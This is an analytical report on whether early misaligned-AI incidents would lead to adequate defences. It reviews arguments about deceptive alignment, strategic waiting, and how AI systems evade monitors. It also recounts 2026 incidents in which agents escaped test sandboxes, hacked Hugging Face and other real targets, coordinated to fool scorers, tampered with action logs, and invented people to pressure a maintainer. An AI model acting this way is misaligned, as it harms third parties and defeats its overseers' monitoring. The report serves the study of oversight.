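# Whether early outbreaks of misaligned AI would lead to adequate defences

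## The claim and the six steps it depends on

Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, expect the first AI systems that act against their operators' wishes to do only limited damage. They argue that people will survive these incidents, and that researchers will use what they learn to build detectors, risk forecasts and countermeasures before AI systems become too capable for anyone to oversee.

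In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their supposedly sealed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

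An event like that makes people safer only if several things go right afterwards, and most of them can go wrong no matter how alarming the event was.

### Events and conclusions

People use the terms in this subject loosely. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a finding by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that definitions of an "AI incident" vary significantly. So the argument needs some definitions first.

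A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims or takes actions its operators did not intend and would not approve of. It need not be malicious or conscious. For example, a system is misaligned if its operators wanted an honest attempt at a test but it cheats because its training rewarded cheating.

An early outbreak is a limited, survivable event in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and affects real systems or people. This excludes laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving and nothing outside the experiment changes. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the event may be a near miss but is not an outbreak. Defrauding a few customers would count as an outbreak, though the agent may not have come close to doing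 anything worse. The Hugging Face break-in was plausibly both an outbreak and a near miss.

A warning shot is an early outbreak that people accept as evidence of a larger danger. An outbreak doesn't become a warning shot until people draw that conclusion, and they can easily fail to draw it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents moving through OpenAI's network using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Two months later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the subsequent break-in a "warning shot" and conceded that some earlier signals should have triggered a response.

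AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a reference site about AI risk, records a broad usage, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one, which requires a disaster on the scale of mass death. An AI system's failed attempt to break its containment would count only under the broad usage. This report's definition sets no minimum number of victims, but it requires that the event affect the world outside the test and that somebody draw the inference.

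### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early argument on the subject is sceptical, though it addresses a slightly different question. In 2017 many AI researchers held that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task) was too far off to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they were in effect waiting for some unspecified future event to make it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and that no such event would come.

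Yudkowsky's argument rests on an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They put groups of three students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and let smoke into it. Five of the eight groups did not react or report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. People look to one another to learn whether there is an emergency, and they see everyone else trying to look calm. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, since most alarms are false, but that it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but he thought each would remain arguable because experts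 would always be able to say that the latest achievement had turned out to be easier than it looked.

The claim in Yudkowsky's essay is about milestones, and an outbreak is a different sort of sign. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an example of each. A fire alarm might be an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. A warning shot might be an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Unlike a medal, a break-in by an AI has victims and can be reported as a crime, so Yudkowsky's essay does not settle whether outbreaks will persuade anyone.

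Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure", from the same essay, applies more directly. He argues that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored in plain text is not competent enough to fix the problem after a hundred million of them leak. On this view, institutions that would respond well to a disaster have mostly taken sensible precautions already. If this holds, an outbreak changes little, because the organisations that most need to learn from it are the worst at learning. But Yudkowsky supports the law with the password example and his experience of donors who kept saying they would give next year. He does not count how many institutions did and did not improve after a disaster, and the law needs that evidence.

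The term "warning shot" is usually traced to *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. AISafety.info calls that essay the term's first use in the AI safety literature. The essay does use the term, but only in one sentence, and Christiano never defines it. He writes as though readers will know what he means.

The sentence is also less hopeful than later uses of the term suggest. Christiano describes a world that has come to depend on AI systems, some of which seek influence for its own sake. From time to time one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police system starts seizing resources to protect itself from decommissioning. Most people understand roughly what is going on, but nobody can say how large the overall risk is, and reducing it may be expensive without a good technical solution. A serious response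 may therefore have to wait for a clear warning shot. But if people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", Christiano writes, there may be no medium-sized warning shots at all, and people may then lack the evidence that would have justified a larger effort.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, later supplied the missing definition, which identifies a warning shot by its effects. It is an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and more supportive of work on it. Pressed to be exact about "substantial", he said the event would have to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical. That is a very high threshold, and COVID-19 probably did not meet it among people who had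 dismissed the idea of an extinction-level pandemic.

If an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes minds, then "warning shots change minds" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The substantive questions are how often outbreaks become warning shots and what people do next. The record before 2026 is not encouraging. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes humanity's response to AI systems that lied to their creators or tried to escape as "a collective shrug", and suggests this was partly because the incidents were rare and happened in contrived laboratory settings. By the definitions above, though, most of those incidents were not outbreaks, whereas the agents of July 2026 got into the servers of a real company.

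### Political will and technical knowledge

An outbreak might supply two quite different things, and arguments about warning shots often run them together.

Political will is the readiness of governments, companies and the public to make the sacrifices that acting requires. Most discussions of warning shots are about political will, and Kokotajlo's definition is entirely about it. It can grow without anyone understanding the problem better. AISafety.info gives the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which turned American opinion on nuclear risk "for better or worse". A frightened public may want a technology stopped, confined to a few firms, or left alone once news coverage fades, but none of these responses provides a way to detect misaligned AI.

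Engineers gain technical knowledge by examining real failures. The usual comparison is with aviation, where investigators study the wreckage of a crash to find the sequence of faults that caused it, which designers had not thought to test for. An AI outbreak could provide the same kind of knowledge if investigators can reconstruct it and researchers can reproduce it under controlled conditions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has described what such an investigation would cover, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the misbehaviour to the particular training runs that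 reinforced it, and ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address those causes. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

The main subject here is technical knowledge. Political will matters insofar as it gets investigators the funding and access to logs they need to produce that knowledge. A good technical fix, in turn, makes action less expensive, so acting requires less political will. Christiano's worry about expensive mitigation applies to a world that lacks such a fix.

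This makes the claim easier to satisfy than the debate over public opinion suggests. A few dozen people with the right access and a budget might be enough to build a detector, even if many sceptics remain unconvinced, although getting a whole industry to use it would probably be harder.

### The six steps

For early outbreaks to lead to adequate defences, all of the following have to happen.

1. A small failure comes first. If the first AI system that seriously works against its operators is also able to defeat them, there is no rehearsal.
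2. People notice the failure and disclose it. An outbreak that stays in one company's logs can teach that company at most.
3. The people who control decisions accept it as evidence of a larger danger. They could instead record it as a software bug, fix the bug and carry on.
4. Resources move to defensive research, meaning work on detecting misaligned behaviour, forecasting its risk and building countermeasures. Money, skilled people and computing power all count, and all of them have other uses.
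5. The research yields defences that work on more capable systems. A detector here is any method that flags misaligned behaviour or the internal state that produces it, and one that catches the agents of 2026 may miss their successors.
6. Developers have the defences in use in time.

The time available to develop defences, or lead time, runs from the first recognisable early outbreak to the point at which AI systems can defeat the available oversight. It could be short. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months, and that she was not sure the world would get another warning shot as clear. This is one person's forecast, which she presents as her own view and not her employer's. If she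 is roughly right, a research programme that needs three years would fail at the last step even if all the earlier steps succeeded.

Because every step has to succeed, the chance of the whole is a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Here each $p$ is the chance that a step goes well given that all the steps before it did. Even if every $p$ is 0.8, the chance that all six steps go well is only about 0.26. At 0.9 it is 0.53, and at 0.7 it is 0.12. For even odds overall, each step needs a chance of about 0.89. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chances, and there is no reason to think they are equal. If five steps are at 0.95 and one is at 0.3, the overall chance is 0.23, and almost all the useful work lies in finding and improving the weak step.

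Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps deserves some suspicion, since anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps. The safeguard is to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps have gone well. A society that discloses an outbreak honestly is probably also better than average at funding research into it, so success at the earlier steps should raise the chances of the later ones.

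Suppose, for example, that we are equally likely to live in a world whose institutions manage each step with a chance of 0.95 or in one where they manage each with a chance of 0.65. The chance of any single step is still 0.8, but the chance of all six rises from 0.26 to 0.41. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure is usually read as pessimistic, but it implies this sort of clustering, in which some institutions fail at nearly everything and others would get nearly everything right.

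The product also covers only one pass through the steps, and there may be several outbreaks. If three independent attempts each had a 0.26 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 0.6. Real attempts would not be independent, because the same companies would face the same commercial pressures each time, and each later outbreak would leave less lead time.

$P$ is the chance that defences arrive by this route, which is different from the chance that they arrive at all. Researchers were working on detectors before July 2026 and would have continued without a break-in. Studying an outbreak might be useful to them even if it only showed that a method they trusted does not work.

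## Whether small failures come before large ones

The first of the six steps depends mostly on the AI systems, because some misaligned system has to act against its operators while it is still weak enough for them to stop. The other five depend on what people do after an outbreak.

How likely small failures are to come before large ones depends on what counts as a small failure. A strong warning is a failed takeover attempt, in which an AI system tries to seize control from humanity and people defeat it. A weak warning is obvious real-world harm from a misaligned system, such as fraud. Both are outbreaks, whether or not people treat them as warning shots. Someone can consistently expect many weak warnings and no strong one, and much of the dispute comes from people meaning different things by "warning".

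### The argument that there will be no rehearsal

Kokotajlo thinks there are few capability levels at which a strong warning could happen. Systems below a certain level are too stupid to do the sort of damage that scares people, and those above a slightly higher level are too smart to fail at takeover if they try. His hypothetical example of a warning between these levels is an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, sets out to conquer the world, and gets as far as North Korea before people stop it. If capabilities rise fast, developers could skip that whole range from one model to the next.

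He adds that a system inside the band would probably realise it was there, and would wait for a better opportunity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training, where a misaligned system could work out that faking good behaviour now would let it gain power later.

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to wait is. Suppose a system would succeed with chance $q$ if it acted now and with chance $Q$ if it acted later, and let $s$ be the chance that it reaches the later date undetected and with its aims unchanged. If failing and being replaced are equally bad for its aims, it does better to wait whenever

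$$s \times Q > q$$

If a system's chance of success is 0.01 now ($q$) and 0.8 later ($Q$), waiting is the better choice unless its chance of lasting long enough ($s$) is below 0.0125. Even a 2% chance of lasting that long would justify waiting. Kokotajlo allows for an exception, in which a system has so little to gain from waiting that it gambles on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like that happening at about 5%.

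Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would give no warning, because it would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down. They also argue that danger does not grow smoothly with capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive therefore almost has to come from a much weaker system, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could conclude that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better one for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could conclude that it was too dumb to spot the trick and that they should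 build a smarter one.

The bioweapon example is about misuse, so it is unusually easy to draw the wrong lesson from it. If an AI attacked someone on its own initiative, it would be harder to blame a terrorist. But people could still decide that the AI attacked because it was stupid, and expect the next, smarter model not to do the same.

### Why some systems might act too early

One person who replied to Kokotajlo asked whether the band is narrow for humans. It is if the test is taking over a country, but many people can kill many others or frighten everyone who hears about it, and almost none of them could conquer anything. The respondent expected AI employees to embezzle, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. They put the probability at perhaps 10–20% that all AI systems would want to take over and so would do nothing frightening short of a failed attempt. They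 thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the other failures until only the patient, treacherous ones remained. The failures already fixed would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people generalised from them.

Gradual progress makes small failures more likely to come first, because if each model is only a little more capable than the last, some model will fall within any range of capability that isn't very narrow. Uneven abilities also help, since a system may write excellent attack code but badly misjudge how closely its operators are watching. Another respondent imagined a system that takes over other people's machines and then wrecks the data centre it runs on because it doesn't know it is running there.

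Frequent retraining also gives a system less reason to wait. Developers replace their models often. A system that expects them to change its aims before it is strong enough to win has a very low $s$, so it loses little by trying now, even if its chances are poor.

Waiting also requires a goal that reaches far enough into the future. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton argues that a model's initial training should teach it what its trainers want before it develops long-term goals or knows that it is in training, and that long-term goals are much harder to instil. A system without long-term goals would misbehave as soon as it would benefit from doing so. But people want AI to run companies and manage long projects, and training on long tasks may produce longer-term goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points to evidence that the ability of leading models to complete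 such tasks is growing exponentially. This makes Wheaton's "less than 1%" look overconfident, although the ability to complete long tasks is not the same as having a long-term goal of one's own.

The most explicit argument that misaligned AIs would attack prematurely is *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The title refers to a video game player who charges in before his team is ready. titotal imagines 1,000 AI systems secretly plotting against humanity, each estimating how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. Most systems are roughly right, but the most overconfident one attacks first. Over many runs, the first attack comes most often at about 3.8 years, and never close to 10.

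With 10 systems, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too soon. Each system has an even chance of guessing 10 years or more, so the chance that none of $n$ systems attacks early is $(1/2)^n$, which is about 0.1% for 10 systems and 12.5% for 3. Because titotal set the target at an 80% chance of success, even a properly prepared attack would fail one time in five.

A second version releases the systems one after another over five years. As the systems improve from one release to the next, the preparation they need falls from 10 years to 1 and their forecasting error shrinks. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the systems that forecast worst were released first.

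titotal warns readers not to take any of these numbers seriously, and names several ways the argument could fail. Very rapid self-improvement could carry a system from harmless to unbeatable before it had time to blunder. Systems might also be cautious enough to allow for their own errors. In the first model, if all 1,000 added about six and a half years to their estimates, around half of the first attacks would no longer be early. titotal replies that it only takes one system that doesn't bother. A laughably bad first attack could also make people complacent.

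The calculation depends most, though, on the assumption that the systems make their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model that all reach the same estimate count as one system, so the chance that the first attack comes early drops back to a half.

### Whether similar systems would all wait together

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one will run many copies. Most other organisations will buy or license it, and the few that compete will imitate a method that is known to work. Developers will also use the first systems to build the next ones. Hubinger concluded that deployed systems will probably all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree.

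He thought this made a warning of deceptive alignment unlikely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this serves some other aim that it can pursue later. It has reason to act early if a rival system might move first, or if its developer might replace it with a model that has different aims. Neither risk matters much if rivals and successors share its aims. In the inequality above, $s$ becomes the chance that *some* system with those aims is still running, which could be close to 1. The systems could then wait for the best moment and all defect at once.

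Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed on almost every point. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but different data for the final training that fits a model to its job, and he thought alignment depends a good deal on that data. Hubinger replied that this final training mostly tells an already general system which task to do, without changing its aims. Shah also thought the argument about cooperation would apply to humans, who are built very much alike and still fail to strike bargains. He added that even two identical systems can fight if each wants something for itself.

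Shah then listed ways a warning could come about. A system might be too incompetent for anyone to call it aligned or misaligned, yet do something that shows what a stronger version would do. A misaligned system might try to deceive people and fail, or try a plan that is unlikely to work because its developer is about to replace it. A person or another AI might also expose it. Shah thought similarity between systems made only exposure by another AI less likely. Hubinger answered that a coordinated defection is less likely to be botched, and that a system whose successor shares its aims has less reason to try an unlikely plan. He agreed that similarity does nothing to stop a person from exposing a system but, unlike Shah, he didn't count a discovery in the laboratory as a warning.

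Shah's deeper objection was that Hubinger needed a sudden jump in what the systems could do together, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a perfect coup. Kokotajlo argued that no jump was necessary. He said that the abilities to take over, to deceive, and to judge whether a takeover would work could each improve smoothly. If systems can deceive and judge their chances before they can take over, their first attempt will still succeed. He compared this to a ship's captain who suspects a mutiny. Discontent can build gradually while the captain hears nothing, because the mutineers are smart enough to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

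Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think that mattered much for predicting the future, since he expected plenty of lesser harm first. He gave estimates for several levels of severity, assuming that progress has no sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could deliberately cause that much damage.

| Severity | Shah's example | His estimate |
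|---|---|---|
| Some real damage, mostly to reputation and trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | A system blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its own designers | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | | 20% |

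Hubinger remained more pessimistic about deception, where by default he expected no warning at all, not even obvious harm from a deployed model. Kokotajlo and Shah agreed that weak warnings would probably come, but disagreed mainly about how people would react. Kokotajlo thought weak warnings would make institutions only moderately more careful, whereas a failed takeover would make them much more careful. Shah thought weak warnings could also make them much more careful. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which examines AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, is closer to Kokotajlo's view and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response.

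The difference matters less for technical knowledge. An engineer who wants to learn how agents hide their actions may learn as much from a well-documented fraud as from a failed coup. This holds only if the coup would have used the same methods, and a system that waits for the right moment to act might use quite different ones.

### When incidents become rarer

In a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought early warnings plausible, because weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will correct them. He also thought that, other things equal, it is better for warnings to come early, because people can control the systems involved more easily and researchers have longer to understand what happened.

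But Carlsmith gave a reason to expect fewer warnings later whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. More capable systems are better at modelling what people want to see and at forecasting which attempts will succeed. He suggested that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or never happen, even if progress is gradual. A system that understands enough to see how power is useful may be close to understanding the consequences of getting caught.

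Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the penalties give it information about which lies those are.

Concealment can arise even without planning. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms could copy themselves. His program moved each new mutant into a test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. Ofria then randomised the test conditions, and the organisms evolved to copy themselves only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

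A fall in incidents can therefore mean that systems misbehave less or that people detect less of what they do:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = N \times m \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of occasions on which a system could misbehave, $m$ is the share of those on which it does, and $d$ is the share of misbehaviour that people detect. If $N$ is 2,000, $m$ is 10% and $d$ is 50%, people record 100 incidents and miss another 100. If $m$ falls to 2%, they record 20 and miss 20. If $d$ falls to 10% instead, they again record 20 but miss 180.

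Distinguishing these cases requires evidence beyond the incident count, which developers could gather in two ways. They can plant known examples of misbehaviour and see how many their monitors catch, which estimates $d$ directly. They can also compare two monitors that work differently. If one catches 40 incidents, the other catches 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the true total is about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, but the method fails if the same trick fools both monitors. Planted examples may also be cruder than anything a capable system would do.

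Developers also have more reason to think they changed the cause of misbehaviour if penalising fraud reduces unrelated kinds of cheating that nobody trained against. But a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of good behaviour if audits keep finding old incidents that the monitors missed. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, learned only on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to manipulate the records of their own actions.

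### Whether good safeguards remove the alarm

Some critics of AI control raise a newer version of Christiano's worry about stopping small failures early. AI control is the study of safeguards that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned and trying to. These critics think control will prevent small and moderate accidents better than the largest ones, so the first public failure will be catastrophic. They point to aviation, where in their view governments acted on problems that people in the industry already knew about only after deaths occurred. They would rather have any accidents come from less capable systems, and they doubt that a company would shut anything down just because its own safety team caught a model misbehaving.

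Defenders of control reply that a caught attempt is evidence of danger too, and that it would be surprising if the best way to get such evidence were to stop looking for it. They also doubt that a useful accident is likely, because it would require a misaligned system strong enough to escape and do visible damage but too weak to have any real chance of winning. The strategies they worry about most are secret sabotage of research and unauthorised copies running inside the company. Outsiders would see neither, so without safeguards people might never find out.

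I think the defenders are right about technical knowledge, because researchers can study the logs of a blocked attempt without anyone having to get hurt. The critics have a better case on political will, because a blocked attempt is at most a near miss and a company can keep it secret. This is a reason to require companies to disclose the attempts they block.

### What the events of 2026 bear on

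There have clearly been weak warnings already. *Scheming in the wild* describes coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the July break-in the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a human. The prediction that AI would cause no obvious real-world harm before a takeover was therefore wrong.

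The build-up was also fairly gradual. OpenAI lists smaller unsanctioned episodes in May and early July, before the break-in. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as a natural result of AI systems cheating on tests for years and then becoming skilled at hacking. This fits Shah's view better than the view that systems will look harmless until they win.

Kokotajlo's band is harder to judge. It exists for weak warnings, since the July agents were capable enough to alarm people and people still stopped them. However, it may be short. If Cotra's forecast of a covert, lasting AI presence inside a company within six months is right, developers will have had less than a year between the July agents and that presence.

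The July incident partly supports both sides of the argument about similarity. The agents cooperated, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, which supports Hubinger's claim that such systems would find it easy to coordinate. But they coordinated on a noisy attack that people discovered, so cooperation did not make them patient. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, which would put more developers in a position to have such accidents. It is still unknown whether those models will make the same mistakes or independent ones.

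The July agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and they made little effort to hide from human investigators over the long run. Their behaviour therefore provides little evidence about deceptive alignment, where Hubinger expected no warning. The incidents of 2026 also could not have refuted strategic waiting, because a system that was waiting that summer would not have caused an incident.

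## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In most of the public cases from 2026, the company that built the model learned of the agent's misbehaviour days, weeks or months later, usually because somebody outside the company reported it or staff went back through old records. Most of these agents made little effort to hide from people, so they should have been easy to notice. The second of the six steps, in which people notice an outbreak and disclose it, has therefore worked only slowly and in part.

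### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Wijk and colleagues report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in runs that began on 7 and 8 July. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Others used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to the internal model.

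Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target software. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July one of them started the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

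Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of each agent's work and reject a flag that came from cheating. So they set out to fool the scorer, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the agents' guess that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The difference matters because an agent that steals answers only wants to pass, while one that studies the scorer also wants to look as if it passed honestly. As far as the outside investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the roughly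 700 agents were trying to get around when they attacked Hugging Face.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to a summary by the blogger Philipp Dubach.

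Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not know whose agent was responsible. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

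On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity inside the company's network, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. The next day, staff following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. The two companies had been separately investigating the same incident, which OpenAI disclosed publicly on 21 July.

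OpenAI's monitoring deserves some credit for this, since its alert led staff to the evidence. But the alert was about later activity that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that during the attack, the monitoring systems failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation.

OpenAI's staff had also seen parts of the problem before. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and accessing the internet against the rules. The evaluation continued after the alert of 27 June. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service until it stopped working, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they knew about. Cyber evaluations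 resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise at the time that the agents' communication was significant.

People inside the company noticed something wrong three times in six weeks, and each time they treated it as a local problem.

Almost everything outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. Its three investigators spent six days on the premises and received about 1,300 transcripts. Because of the number and length of the transcripts, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that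 this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

### How one disclosure led to others

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April.

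The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it kept going.
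- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took and used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment.

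The runs had been easy to miss because there were only six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Finding them took a deliberate search of all the transcripts for this particular problem, which Anthropic says it did because of OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and exploited a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August in a post about third-party cyber evaluations. Neither company says outright that Anthropic's search led to Irregular's discovery, but the two-day gap and the near-identical mistake make it likely.

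OpenAI had meanwhile begun a wider review of its models' past behaviour, which turned up an incident unrelated to any hacking test. On 18 June, an agent answering a question about public spending on medicines had gone to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the blocks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The Australian government also looked into contacts with three other official websites and concluded that they were normal visits to public pages.

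OpenAI notified Australia of this on 10 September, 84 days after the event, or 83 by Australian dates, which put the access on 19 June. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for disclosures and said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". Emails and texts made public on 23 November show that OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August and that officials did not see the email until 11 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public learned of the access on 23 September, when the prime minister announced it, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and other outlets reported.

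### Cases that surfaced by other routes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, detected an incident in its own tests while they were still running. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents directed at real people and organisations without permission, across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

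In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run. The team caught the agent through general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation itself. The maintainer whom the agent was pressing to approve its code had already recognised the code as malicious, but could not tell that the request came from an AI agent in a government test. Hugging Face had the same difficulty, since it could see the attack but not its source.

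The last major case came to light on 4 September, when outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company had stayed quiet for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

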